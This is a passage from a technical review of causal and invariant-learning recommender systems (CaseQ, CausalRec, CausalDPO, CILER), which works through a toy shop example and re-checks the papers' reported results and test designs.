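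In the toy shop, the bound can be close to the adjusted probability. Summer and winter are equally common, and an ice-cream buyer also buys a T-shirt 30% of the time in summer and 2% of the time in winter, so the adjusted probability is 16%. If the network assigns summer a probability of 6/7 based on the ice cream, the first term is −1.591 and the penalty is 0.283. The bound is then −1.874, which corresponds to a probability of 15.4%. If the network assigns each season a probability of 1/2, there is no penalty, but the bound corresponds to only 7.7%.

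A guess of 15/16 for summer makes the bound exact. The paper gives a slightly different condition, that Q should equal the true probability of each context given both the history and the next event. In the shop, that probability is 180/182, or 99%, for summer, which gives a bound of 15.5%. The 15/16 is the probability of summer if somebody had handed out the ice cream regardless of season. The paper's slip doesn't invalidate the bound, which holds for any guess.

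### A prior from random histories

The bound still needs P(C), the general frequency of each context. A uniform distribution would be the simplest choice, but it would pull the guesses towards equal weights even if some contexts were rare. Averaging the guesses over every history in the training data would take a lot of computation, and Yang and colleagues expect it to be biased when the data come from a limited period. They generate a small number R of random pseudo-sequences instead, and average the network's guesses for those:

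P̂(C) = (1/R) Σ Q(C|S′ⱼ), summed over the pseudo-sequences S′ⱼ.

In the shop, each season had a weight of 50% because half of the shoppers came in each season. A random list of products contains no information about how many people shop in winter. The average over such lists shows which contexts the network tends to guess when its input is noise, and it changes during training because the same network produces it. The penalty therefore keeps the guesses for real users from differing too much from the guesses for noise. This may be a sensible way to restrain an overconfident network, but it does not estimate how common each context is, which the adjustment formula requires.

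### Paths through parallel sub-networks

The most direct design would give every context its own sub-network, a sequence model such as a recurrent or attention layer. A branching unit would compare a representation of the user's history with a learned vector for each context, and a softmax would turn the resulting scores into weights. The final output would be the weighted sum of the sub-networks' outputs. With 16 contexts, though, the design would need 16 sub-networks, and each might have little data to learn from.

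CaseQ reduces the number of sub-networks needed by stacking D layers of K sub-networks and treating each path through the layers as a context, which gives K^D contexts. With K = 4 and D = 2, eight sub-networks provide 16 paths. A path's probability is the product of the weights along it. For example, if two layers of two sub-networks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the first layer and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second, the four paths have probabilities of 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The penalty uses these path probabilities and is multiplied by an adjustable weight α.

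CaseQ's paths share sub-networks, so a path that was rare in training can consist of parts that other paths have trained well. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason CaseQ might cope with a new context. If one layer had learned to separate winter from summer and the other to separate sales from ordinary days, the network could handle its first winter sale by combining parts it already had. But nothing in the training makes the layers specialize this way. Adding sub-networks and layers improved the results on the recommendation data up to a point and then made them worse, probably through overfitting.

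The network also departs from the formula by blending the sub-networks' outputs at every layer. The second layer receives a single blended representation, so the network never computes a separate prediction for each of the 16 paths. When the layers are non-linear, averaging representations gives a different result from averaging final predictions, unless the branching units put nearly all their weight on one path.

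### Why the objective can still learn the false link

A more basic problem is that a model that has kept the false link can score as well on the training objective as one that has removed it. Suppose CaseQ has two hidden contexts and predicts in both that 26% of ice-cream buyers will buy a T-shirt. If its guess about each user's context equals the prior, the penalty is zero. The "adjusted" probability is also 26%, the same as ordinary training gives.

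This model scores better than the correct one because 26% of the log's 700 ice-cream buyers did buy the T-shirt, and the objective rewards matching the log. Averaged over those buyers, the log-likelihood is −0.573 when the model predicts 26% and −0.605 when it predicts the true adjusted rate of 16%. The same argument applies to any log. If the network is flexible enough, the solution of ordinary training reaches the highest value the objective allows, whatever the weight on the penalty.

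A recorded season avoids this problem. The shop can fit the 30% rate on summer records and the 2% rate on winter records, and the formula then gives 16%. With a hidden context, the two rates can take any values that fit the log as a whole, so they could be 50% and 2%, or 26% and 26%. Backdoor adjustment requires contexts that block the backdoor path, and the bound does not guarantee that the learned contexts do so. Any benefit of CaseQ must therefore come from something else, such as the division into sub-networks or the way the penalty restrains a network with limited data.

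### Conditioning under another name

At prediction time, CaseQ weights its sub-networks by the context it infers from the user's history. If the inference were perfect and the network averaged its predictions, it would compute Σ P(Y|S, c) P(c|S), which equals the ordinary conditional probability P(Y|S) by the law of total probability. For a shopper whose only known purchase is ice cream, this is again the pooled rate of 26%, not the 16% that the intervention would give.

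This may help a recommender. A longer history could include a scarf and gloves as well as the ice cream. The branching unit could then put most of its weight on winter, and the network would recommend the cake, as the season-aware model did. In that case, CaseQ substitutes for the missing date. But if ice cream is the only clue, the network will still infer summer in January, as in the original story.

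There is some direct evidence for preferring the current context to an average. In *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) also infer unrecorded influences from a user's interactions, with pregnancy as their main example. They divide each user's sequence into equal pieces and estimate the user's preferences in each, letting them develop from one piece to the next. To predict future interactions, they compared using the latest estimated preferences with averaging the predictions from all the earlier pieces. The latest preferences worked better on their data, so they made them the default. This isn't an exact test of adjustment, since it averages over periods in one user's life and not over contexts in the whole population, but it suggests that averaging can discard useful information about what is happening now.

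### Widening the gap

Yang and colleagues imitated the delay between training a model and using it by holding back the end of each user's sequence. They trained the model on the earlier events, validated it on the next event, and tested it on events after that. The gap is the number of events between the validation event and the test event. They compared CaseQ with three existing models: GRU4Rec, a recurrent network that reads events one after another; SASRec, which uses attention; and SSE-PT, which adds a learned vector for each user. In each comparison, CaseQ used the same kind of layer as the other model.

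The table gives NDCG@10. The longer gap is 30 events on MovieLens and 20 on Yelp, where sequences are shorter. The drops are calculated from the raw scores.

| Data and base model | Base model, no gap → gap | Drop | CaseQ, no gap → gap | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, GRU4Rec | 0.436 → 0.371 | 14.9% | 0.448 → 0.406 | 9.4% |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.453 → 0.384 | 15.2% | 0.462 → 0.429 | 7.1% |
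| MovieLens, SSE-PT | 0.465 → 0.397 | 14.6% | 0.476 → 0.443 | 6.9% |
| Yelp, GRU4Rec | 0.428 → 0.395 | 7.7% | 0.440 → 0.426 | 3.2% |
| Yelp, SASRec | 0.436 → 0.402 | 7.8% | 0.452 → 0.433 | 4.2% |
| Yelp, SSE-PT | 0.451 → 0.405 | 10.2% | 0.462 → 0.440 | 4.8% |

CaseQ's improvement over the base models grows from 2–4% without a gap to 8–12% with one. Hit ratios follow the same pattern. On MovieLens, GRU4Rec's fell from 0.730 to 0.603 and CaseQ's from 0.736 to 0.660. On Yelp, SASRec's fell from 0.734 to 0.682 and CaseQ's from 0.744 to 0.719.

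Several of the paper's printed percentages don't match these scores. Most of the printed gains divide the improvement by CaseQ's own score instead of the base model's, which slightly understates them. At a gap of 30, for example, CaseQ's gain over GRU4Rec is 9.4%, but the paper prints 8.7%. The paper also understates one of CaseQ's drops. The hit ratio of its attention version on MovieLens fell from 0.752 to 0.675, a drop of 10.2%, but the paper prints 9.3%. The paper's main claim is that CaseQ reduces the performance drop by 47.77% in NDCG and 35.73% in hit ratio. Those figures average only the three MovieLens comparisons, and the same averages computed from the raw scores are 47.6% and 33.6%.

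The scores are averages over five runs, without error bars. At the longer gap, CaseQ does clearly better in all six comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The differences of about 0.01 at gap zero are harder to judge.

CaseQ's advantage could also come from its size, since it has several sub-networks per layer where the base model has one. Yang and colleagues checked this on two other datasets, badges awarded to users of the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and fault records from cash machines. They compared CaseQ with two networks of the same size, one that averaged its parallel parts and one that learned how to weight them in each layer. Both did little better than a single model and lost accuracy as the gap grew, while CaseQ remained more accurate. The second comparison is more informative, because a network with learned weighting and no penalty is close to CaseQ without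 the causal argument. But those datasets have only 22 and 7 types of event, and Yang and colleagues report no such comparison for films or restaurants. They also don't report results for CaseQ with the penalty switched off.

### What changes over thirty ratings

The gap is measured in events, so its length in days varies by user. A person who posts two Yelp reviews a month takes ten months to reach a gap of 20, while a more active reviewer may take a week. Two test events at the same gap can fall in different seasons, and a test event can fall in the same season as the training data. The Yelp test also includes only people with at least 24 reviews, because shorter sequences went entirely into training.

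On MovieLens, a gap of 30 ratings may last less than an hour. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (Fan, Ji and colleagues, 2023) examined 4.2 million ratings from 2015 to 2018 and found that 49% of users entered all their ratings within a single day and 86% within five days. The median user entered 98 ratings. Yang and colleagues used an older collection of one million ratings, for which the shares may differ, but if its users behaved at all similarly, few of them went from summer to winter between the training and test events.

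The rating timestamps are also poor evidence of when people watched the films. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the timestamp records when a user added a rating. Someone who watched the *Harry Potter* films over ten years may rate them all in a minute. A hot summer or a Christmas holiday could have affected their viewing, but it would be almost impossible to detect that from the order of the ratings.

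The order mostly reflects the site's procedure. In the period that Fan and colleagues studied, new users divided points among groups of films and then saw a list of mostly well-known titles that suited their choices. After 15 ratings they gained access to a much larger pool, and the site's recommender showed them a new page of films each time they submitted ratings. Among 2,544 users who finished in 2015, the first 15 ratings covered 2,240 different films, while ratings 76 to 90 covered 4,468. The share of ratings in a user's three favourite genres fell from about 90% in the first 15 ratings to about 74% in the last 15.

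As a user continues, the candidate films become more numerous and less famous, so later test events are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to season or fashion. A model trained on the early part of each sequence had fewer examples to learn from of the films in the later part, and its accuracy would fall even if it had learned no spurious correlation. The drop is about twice as large on MovieLens as on Yelp for two of the three base models, although 20 restaurant reviews probably span far more time than 30 film ratings. The datasets differ in too many ways for this to prove much, but it isn't what we would expect if calendar time were the main cause.

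CaseQ's hidden contexts on MovieLens could well correspond to stages of a rating session. The site shows users famous films on early pages and obscure ones on later pages, so the next films a user rates are about as well known as the last ones. The page is a common cause of past and next ratings, so inferring it should improve predictions. But the model would be learning how the MovieLens site works, which would be of little use to a streaming service deciding what to recommend in December.

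A shuffling experiment supports this reading. Fan and colleagues put each user's training ratings in random order and trained the models again. SASRec's hit ratio fell by 42%, from 0.103 to 0.060, and two other sequence models lost about half of theirs. The order of the ratings clearly contains information, and they attribute most of it to the site's recommender. *Does It Look Sequential?* (2024) proposes a test that needs less computation, because it keeps the trained model and shuffles only the test sequences. This test could also be useful for CaseQ's branching unit. If shuffling a user's history barely changed the inferred contexts, they would probably represent that user's lasting tastes rather than the conditions of the moment.

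Yang and colleagues did not compare their learned contexts with anything observed. They plotted the contexts' probabilities along a sequence and found that different contexts dominated at different times, which they interpret as evidence of distribution shift. The same plot could result from a rating session that moves from famous to obscure films. They acknowledge that it may be difficult or impossible to say what a learned context means in the real world. But they ordered the Yelp reviews by date, so they could have checked whether any context became more probable in winter or at weekends. They could also have compared CaseQ with a model that took the month as an input.

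### Ranked against how many films?

How good a hit ratio of 0.73 is on a catalogue of 3,415 films depends on how many films the model had to rank. To save computation, many studies rank the correct item against a random sample of about 100 items that the user did not choose, called negatives. Random guessing then gives a hit ratio at ten of 10/101, or 9.9%, compared with 0.3% when the model must rank all 3,415 films.

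Neither the main text nor the appendix of the CaseQ paper says whether its scores come from ranking every item or only a sample, but the scores strongly suggest sampling. When Fan and colleagues ranked every film, SASRec's hit ratio on their MovieLens extract was only 0.103. Hou and colleagues ranked the correct film against 100 sampled negatives and reported 0.82 for SASRec on the one-million-rating collection. CaseQ's SASRec baseline, at 0.742, is much closer to the sampled figure.

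Sampling hides large errors by making the task easier. Suppose a model ranks the correct film 250th out of 3,415. On average, only about seven of 100 randomly chosen films would be among the 249 ranked above it, so the test would usually count the film as a top-ten hit, although few users would scroll down far enough to see it. Fan and colleagues warn that sampled scores can rank models differently from scores over the full catalogue. CaseQ might keep its advantage under a full ranking, but we can't tell from its published scores.

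### CausalRec: looking for causes inside the history

CausalRec, published in October 2025, searches for causes among the user's recorded behaviours. Hou and colleagues had in mind cases such as a phone purchase that leads the buyer to get both a cable and a case. Unlike CaseQ, CausalRec tries to infer which purchases influenced which, and its causal graph leaves out the hidden common cause that CaseQ assumes.

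The method calculates the covariances of the representations that an attention network computes for the items in a history. During training, one penalty favours a small number of links, and a second is supposed to exclude loops, in which an item would indirectly cause itself. This second penalty uses a matrix A of the squared link strengths. The diagonal of A measures one-step routes from an item back to itself, the diagonal of A² two-step routes, and so on. The trace of e^A adds up all of these and equals the number of items n only if no loop exists.

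CausalRec converts the learned graph into a matrix of ones and zeros. It then multiplies the attention score of each linked pair by 1 + α, where α is an adjustable strength, and leaves the other scores unchanged. An earlier method, Causer, removed items that seemed causally irrelevant. Hou and colleagues boost the relevant items instead, because an incorrect link then does less harm. When they removed items in their own model, NDCG fell on all four datasets.

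As written in the paper, the loop penalty applies to the covariance matrix itself, which can't work. Covariance is symmetric, so a link from the cable to the case always comes with an equal link back, which is already a loop. Only a matrix of zeros meets the condition. In practice the penalty would shrink all the covariances without setting a direction for any of them. The direction has to come from the network's attention mask, which lets earlier items influence later ones but not the reverse.

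The reported results are very good. The table gives NDCG@10 and the hit ratio at ten, both as percentages, for the best competing model on each measure, CausalRec, and CausalRec without its graph (equivalent to SASRec). The Foursquare dataset contains about ten months of restaurant check-ins in Tokyo, while LastFM and KGRec-music record what people listened to.

| Data | Best competitor | CausalRec | CausalRec without the graph |
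|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 60.75 / 82.25 | 72.40 / 88.94 | 59.97 / 82.92 |
| Foursquare | 24.45 / 39.24 | 39.94 / 53.89 | 20.02 / 35.92 |
| LastFM | 13.57 / 19.03 | 16.36 / 24.00 | 13.43 / 18.30 |
| KGRec-music | 75.37 / 93.21 | 79.70 / 95.77 | 75.32 / 93.15 |

The average gains over the best competitor are 8.6 percentage points in NDCG and 7.2 in hit ratio. This resolves most of the earlier doubt about the hit-ratio gain, because the table matches the abstract's 7.21, if that means percentage points, but not the introduction's 4.71.

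The comparison with other models may not have been fair. Hou and colleagues tuned CausalRec's boost and sparsity settings by searching 17 values of each, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁸, but left the competitors at the default settings from their original papers. GRU4Rec reached a hit ratio of only 13.5% on MovieLens, compared with the 9.9% expected from guessing, while Yang and colleagues reported 73% for GRU4Rec on the same collection of ratings. The two test procedures differ somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. SASRec was a much stronger competitor. Comparing CausalRec with and without its graph is more trustworthy because the rest of the network stays the same.

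Without the penalty that favours few links, NDCG was 62.96 on MovieLens and 25.04 on Foursquare, so the penalty accounts for about three quarters of what the graph adds on both datasets. A sparse graph might help because real causes are few, as the authors believe. It might also help by making the network concentrate on fewer items, whether or not those items are causes.

The tests cannot separate the two explanations because conditions do not change between training and testing. Each model trains on the earlier events in a sequence and predicts the last one, with only a single validation event in between. In the toy shop, the adjusted model led to fewer sales than the pooled model on the usual mix of shoppers, because a spurious correlation remains useful while conditions stay the same. CausalRec could therefore make a large gain in an unchanged setting by using such correlations better,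 so the gain is not evidence that it has removed them.

### The season that the graph leaves out

CausalRec's guarantee assumes that no hidden common cause exists, because it requires the items' noise terms to be independent. They aren't independent when a shared cause such as summer goes unrecorded. Hou and colleagues say that one older family of causal-discovery methods assumes there are no unmeasured confounders, but they don't list this assumption among the limits of their own method.

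According to the paper, layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, makes the noise terms independent by giving them equal variances. Rescaling can equalise variances, but it does not change correlation. In the toy log, the correlation between buying ice cream and buying a T-shirt is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, 0.035/(0.477 × 0.367), or 0.20. It is still 0.20 after both variables are rescaled to a variance of one. A graph that contains only these two purchases, with independent noise, can explain the correlation only by an arrow from one to the other, so the method would treat a spurious link created by the season as causal.

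The same difficulty affects the examples that Hou and colleagues offer as evidence of correct discovery. In four MovieLens cases, CausalRec's explanation for its recommendation was another film from the same series in the user's history. The causal arrow between the films follows the order in which users rated them, and most users were probably rating from memory while the site's recommender suggested similar titles. Someone who watched a sequel because they enjoyed the first film would leave the same record as someone who saw both films years earlier and rated the sequel because MovieLens listed it on the next page.

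## A language-model recommender: learning what holds across periods

CausalRec can't correct for the effect of summer if the season isn't recorded, because in an undivided log a link created by the weather looks just like one created by taste. But a liking for desserts lasts all year, while the link between ice cream and T-shirts weakens or vanishes when the weather changes. Invariant learning uses this difference by dividing the data into environments, meaning parts collected under similar conditions, and favouring associations that hold in all of them. CausalDPO, a method published in 2026, applies this idea to a recommender built on a large language model.

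### A link that exists only in changeable weather

Suppose the shop's log covers equal numbers of changeable and steady weeks. In changeable weeks, half the days are hot and half are cool. In steady weeks, every day is mild. On hot days, 75% of shoppers buy ice cream and 40% buy a beach T-shirt. On cool days, 25% buy ice cream and nobody buys a T-shirt. On mild days, the rates are 50% and 20%. The two purchases are independent on any given day. Ice-cream buyers also like cake in every kind of weather.

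| Rate among ice-cream buyers / others | Changeable weeks | Steady weeks | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt | 30% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 25% / 15% |
| Cake | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% | 30% / 10% |

Ordinary training on the whole log learns both links. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to keep only the stable one. The method splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The pair is an invariant predictor if the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment. For the usual error measures, this means that the average outcome for a given value of Φ must be the same in each environment where that value occurs. Ice cream meets this condition as a predictor of cake but not of the T-shirt, because ice-cream buyers take a T-shirt 30% of the time in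 changeable weeks and 20% in steady ones. A model that ignores ice cream and predicts a 20% chance of a T-shirt for everybody does meet the condition.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for the most accurate predictor that meets the condition:

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e.

R_e is the average error in environment e. The problem is hard to solve directly, since every candidate Φ requires finding the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains:

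minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

The slope shows whether scaling the model's scores up or down would reduce the error in that environment. If it would, the model is not optimal there and receives a penalty weighted by λ.

For the T-shirt, the model predicts 20% + a for ice-cream buyers and 20% − a for others, and we measure squared error. The right value of a, written s, is 0.10 in changeable weeks and 0 in steady ones. If w multiplies a, the slope of the error with respect to w is −2a(s − a) at w = 1. Ordinary training gives a = 0.05, where the slope is −0.005 in changeable weeks and +0.005 in steady ones, so a stronger link would reduce the error in changeable weeks and increase it in steady ones. The best value of a falls to 0.025 with λ = 100 and to about 0.0026 with λ = 1,000, which gives predictions of 20.3% and 19.7%. The cake link is unaffected, because both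 slopes are already zero at a = 0.10.

Like backdoor adjustment, this gives up some accuracy on the old mix of weeks, because the T-shirt link does help in half of them.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives a regression example in which the invariant predictor is also the causal one. The link between buying ice cream and buying cake, however, is invariant but not causal, because both purchases come from a liking for desserts.

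### When the penalty fails

The method needs environments in which the false link varies. If every week in the log were changeable, the false link would look as stable as the taste for cake.

IRM also needs enough environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) analyses a linear model in which some features reflect the environment and the rest are invariant. IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses *only* the environmental features has a lower training error than the invariant one. If ice cream, sun cream and iced coffee each vary with the weather in their own way, the shop needs at least four environments. An item embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so a modern recommender could need far more environments than the four seasons provide.

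Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for non-linear models, a predictor that is not invariant can still score almost perfectly on the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that IRMv1 approximates the original problem poorly when each environment is small, so having enough environments may not help.

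In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1, the practical version, can miss the natural invariance and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. This happens even on very simple problems modelled on the original motivating examples. They trace the failures to the gap between IRMv1 and the full definition.

That gap can be wide, as the two-season shop from the start shows. Shoppers buy T-shirts 30% of the time in summer and 2% of the time in winter, whether or not they buy ice cream, so no predictor that lacks the season meets the full definition, not even a constant one. But if the model outputs a probability through a logistic function, giving every shopper a score of zero makes the IRMv1 penalty vanish, because multiplying zero by w changes nothing. That model predicts a 50% chance of a T-shirt purchase all year. Adding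 the season as an input satisfies the full definition, but only trivially, because "summer" never occurs in the winter environment and there is nothing to compare. Requiring invariance can remove an unstable link between purchases, but it doesn't provide an estimate of T-shirt sales in January.

### Training a language model on preference pairs

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a recommender that writes its recommendation as text. The prompt describes the user's history, the model generates the next item, and the system matches that text to an item in the catalogue. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reproduce the items that users chose next. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred item y_w and a rejected item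 y_l. The preferred item is one the user responded to well, and the paper's method, CausalDPO, draws the rejected one at random.

DPO compares the model π with a frozen copy, π_ref, saved before this stage. Its loss for one comparison is

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the model to its frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred item and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the difference is log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

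Zhao and colleagues argue that this stage amplifies spurious correlations. In their example, demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together during COVID-19 lockdowns, so a model could learn to recommend medical supplies to people who like fitness equipment. If the lockdowns made certain items more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones, DPO would reward the model for favouring those items.

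An idealised calculation supports the claim. Suppose fine-tuning has already made the frozen copy match the log's purchase probabilities p, and training draws rejected items uniformly from the catalogue. When a T-shirt and a cake meet in a comparison, the odds that the T-shirt is the preferred one are p(T-shirt)/p(cake). A flexible model minimises the loss when the difference inside σ equals the logarithm of those odds, which gives

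π(T-shirt)/π(cake) = [p(T-shirt)/p(cake)]^(1 + 1/β).

Fine-tuning and DPO both learn from the same log, so DPO amplifies preferences the model has already learned. If 26% of ice-cream buyers take a T-shirt next and 20% take a cake, the odds of recommending the T-shirt over the cake are 1.3 after fine-tuning. DPO raises them to 1.69 with β = 1. With β = 0.1, it raises them to about 18, which turns a slight preference in the pooled log into an almost exclusive recommendation. DPO sharpens every difference in the log this way, including those that come from real tastes.

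The paper's proof overstates how much the model's reliance on an environmental feature grows. The paper expresses the model's log-probability as a weighted sum of an environmental feature and task-relevant features, and concludes that the environmental weight grows at every training step if the feature is more common in preferred items. But comparisons that the model already gets right contribute less to each update, so growth can stop. If the feature favours the preferred item in three quarters of comparisons and the rejected one in the rest, a model relying on this feature alone stops at odds of three to one. The proof would also apply unchanged to a feature that reflects taste.

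### Clusters in place of environments

The log doesn't record whether a lockdown or a season influenced a purchase, so CausalDPO infers environments during training. For each batch of examples, it reduces the language model's internal representation of each prompt to a shorter vector and clusters the vectors with DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. DBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data, given settings for how dense a region must be. Each example then gets a degree of membership in every cluster based on its distance from the centres. For instance, an example at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another belongs 73% to the nearer cluster and 27% to the other.

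CausalDPO minimizes the DPO loss plus λ times the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between clusters. MMD compares the similarity of model outputs within each of two sets to the similarity across the sets. With a suitable similarity measure, it is zero only if both sets have the same distribution. CausalDPO computes MMD on the model's outputs for preferred items, such as the probabilities it assigns to them.

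CausalDPO is better described as a form of invariant learning than as backdoor adjustment, which is what Zhao and colleagues call it. They write out the adjustment formula as a sum over clusters, which they treat as values of the confounder, but their training algorithm doesn't compute that sum. It computes the usual DPO loss on the whole batch and adds the penalty.

Its penalty also measures something different from IRM's. The penalty would work well on the shop's two links if the changeable and steady weeks were the environments. Of the shoppers who buy a T-shirt, 75% also buy ice cream in changeable weeks and 50% in steady ones, so a model that relies on ice cream gives the T-shirts they bought different scores in the two periods and is penalized. Among cake buyers, the corresponding share is 75% in both periods, so the cake link adds no penalty.

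Now suppose ice-cream buyers make up 50% of one cluster and 20% of another, while in both clusters 30% of ice-cream buyers and 10% of everyone else still buy cake. Ice-cream buyers are then 75% of the cake buyers in one cluster and 43% in the other. The score distributions differ, so the penalty discourages a stable link that IRM would not penalize. This is likely to happen often, because DBSCAN groups examples with similar representations, and people with similar histories probably have similar tastes.

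### Which baseline the 24.06% refers to

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and simulated four kinds of shift. For popularity shift, the test set was a sample of Yelp interactions balanced across popular and obscure businesses. For temporal shift, it was the latest fifth of each user's MovieLens ratings. For exposure shift, it was the latest fifth of ratings from the book-sharing site BookCrossing, and another model filled in missing ratings to simulate users who had seen every book. A mixed test on Yelp combined 80% popularity shift with 20% temporal shift.

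The eight competitors were SASRec, three language models with supervised fine-tuning (BIGRec, RW and D³) and four with preference training (DMPO, SDPO, RosePO and SPRec). The table gives percentages. Its last column, calculated from the published scores, shows the average relative gain over the best competitor in hit ratio and NDCG, each at ten and at twenty.

| Shift and data | Best competitor, HR@10 / NDCG@10 | CausalDPO | Mean gain, four measures |
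|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, Yelp | 1.02 / 0.61 | 1.53 / 0.77 | 22.3% |
| Temporal, MovieLens | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 15.8% |
| Exposure, BookCrossing | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 13.4% |
| Mixed, Yelp | 0.51 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.24 | 44.9% |

The scores are low because the models had to rank the whole catalogue. A hit ratio of 0.61% means about six successes in 1,000 tests, while picking ten films at random from MovieLens would succeed about once in 1,000.

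For temporal shift, Zhao and colleagues claim an average gain of 24.06%. This is the gain over SPRec, which was the best competitor on Yelp but not on MovieLens. The individual gains over SPRec are 10.9%, 16.7%, 43.7% and 25.0%. The 43.7% is for the hit ratio at twenty, on which SPRec scored lowest of all eight competitors. SDPO equalled SPRec on both measures at ten and beat every other competitor on both measures at twenty, and the gain over SDPO is 15.8%. The abstract uses this correct comparison in its overall gain of 17.17%, which is the average of 22.3%, 15.8% and 13.4%.

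The 44.9% gain for mixed shift is also misleading. CausalDPO's gains are 4% and 9% for the top ten recommendations but 99% and 68% for the top twenty. The scores imply that positions 11 to 20 contained nearly twice as many correct items as the top ten, which would be odd if the items were ranked by preference.

The temporal test may also involve little change of period. If these MovieLens users entered their ratings as quickly as the users Fan and colleagues studied, the latest fifth of the ratings mostly comes from the end of a rating session.

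### What the added term contributes

CausalDPO differs from the other systems in everything from the prompts to the fine-tuning, so removing stages from it gives a better idea of what its preference stage does. The scores are again HR@10 / NDCG@10, in per cent. The plain DPO scores come from a separate comparison that did not include Yelp.

| | Yelp | MovieLens | BookCrossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.47 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.52 / 0.30 |
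| Plain DPO | – | 0.43 / 0.20 | 0.19 / 0.10 |
| CausalDPO | 1.53 / 0.77 | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.64 / 0.37 |

On Yelp, fine-tuning alone reaches a hit ratio of 1.47, compared with 1.02 for the best competitor. Almost 90% of CausalDPO's improvement in hit ratio over that competitor is thus achieved before its preference stage begins. Even the version with neither stage scores 1.32. BIGRec, which also relies on supervised fine-tuning with the same data, scores only 0.77, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

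On MovieLens, CausalDPO's hit ratio is 0.58 in this comparison and 0.61 in the main results. This 0.03 difference is as large as the gain over fine-tuning alone, and the paper gives no error bars, so the temporal result could be partly noise. The improvement on BookCrossing is larger, about 23% on both measures.

Plain DPO did worse than no preference training on both datasets where we can compare them. This is good evidence that something goes wrong during preference training, and a change in conditions seems to matter. DMPO, a variant of DPO, almost equalled BIGRec on an unshifted BookCrossing test (1.61 against 1.64) but fell far behind on the shifted one (0.19 against 0.53). Zhao and colleagues also found that their model recommended popular items more often and obscure ones less after DPO. Adding the penalty to three other forms of preference training raised the hit ratio every time.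 The penalty seems to limit the damage from DPO, though on MovieLens a developer could avoid most of that damage by stopping after fine-tuning.

It is less clear whether the penalty works by removing spurious correlations. CausalDPO also beat every competitor on unshifted data, by an average of about 8% on MovieLens and 9% on BookCrossing, whereas the invariant model in the shop lost accuracy when the mix of weeks stayed the same. Part of CausalDPO's benefit is therefore probably general protection against overfitting. But its gains are larger under shift (15.8% and 13.4%), so there may also be a benefit specific to shifted data. In plots of the learned representations, the clusters corresponded to popularity levels on Yelp and to successive stages on MovieLens. That is more than Yang and colleagues showed for CaseQ's hidden contexts, but the CausalDPO paper doesn't measure how closely the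 clusters match these categories.

### Logs without environment labels

Clustering is a common way to make up for the missing labels. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Self-supervised Recommendation*, give the example of a job site whose log links full-time jobs with users who have four or six years of experience, but not with those who have five or seven. Their method groups interactions with K-means clustering and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each user or item feature. A penalty discourages weights that would need to change in different directions in different clusters. ZIN, described in *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), uses additional information recorded with each example to learn how to divide the data.

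We can divide the same log in ways that lead to opposite conclusions. If we split the shop's records at random, ice-cream buyers take the T-shirt 25% of the time in both halves, so the false link looks invariant. We could also sort the cake records into one group with rates of 40% and 0% and another with 20% and 20%. These average to the true 30% and 10%, but the real taste for desserts now looks unstable. We could not determine which division is right by collecting more data.

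*Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models with a hidden environment. It divides a user's preferences into a stable part z₁ and a part z₂ that responds to the environment. If we replace z₁ with z₁ + z₂ and have the next layer subtract z₂, every prediction stays the same, but the supposedly stable part now varies with the environment. An unrestricted model can therefore fit the log perfectly and still include the weather's effect in the part meant to be stable.

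Their method, CILER, restricts the model in two ways. The distribution of the hidden environment must depend on recorded information about the user, through a standard family of distributions such as the Gaussian. The environment-sensitive preferences must influence one another through polynomials, whose coefficients also depend on the recorded information. Wang, Gong and colleagues prove that two such models which fit the data equally well must agree on the environment-sensitive preferences, apart from their order and a separate rescaling of each one. The theorem requires three conditions:

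- The recorded information varies enough. With a Gaussian environment of three dimensions, the log needs at least seven user contexts that change the distribution in independent ways.
- The researchers have chosen the right family of distributions, a high enough polynomial degree and the right causal order.
- Different preferences always lead to different item scores, and the observed choices reveal the distribution of those scores. The paper acknowledges that this is a stronger requirement than fitting the choices well.

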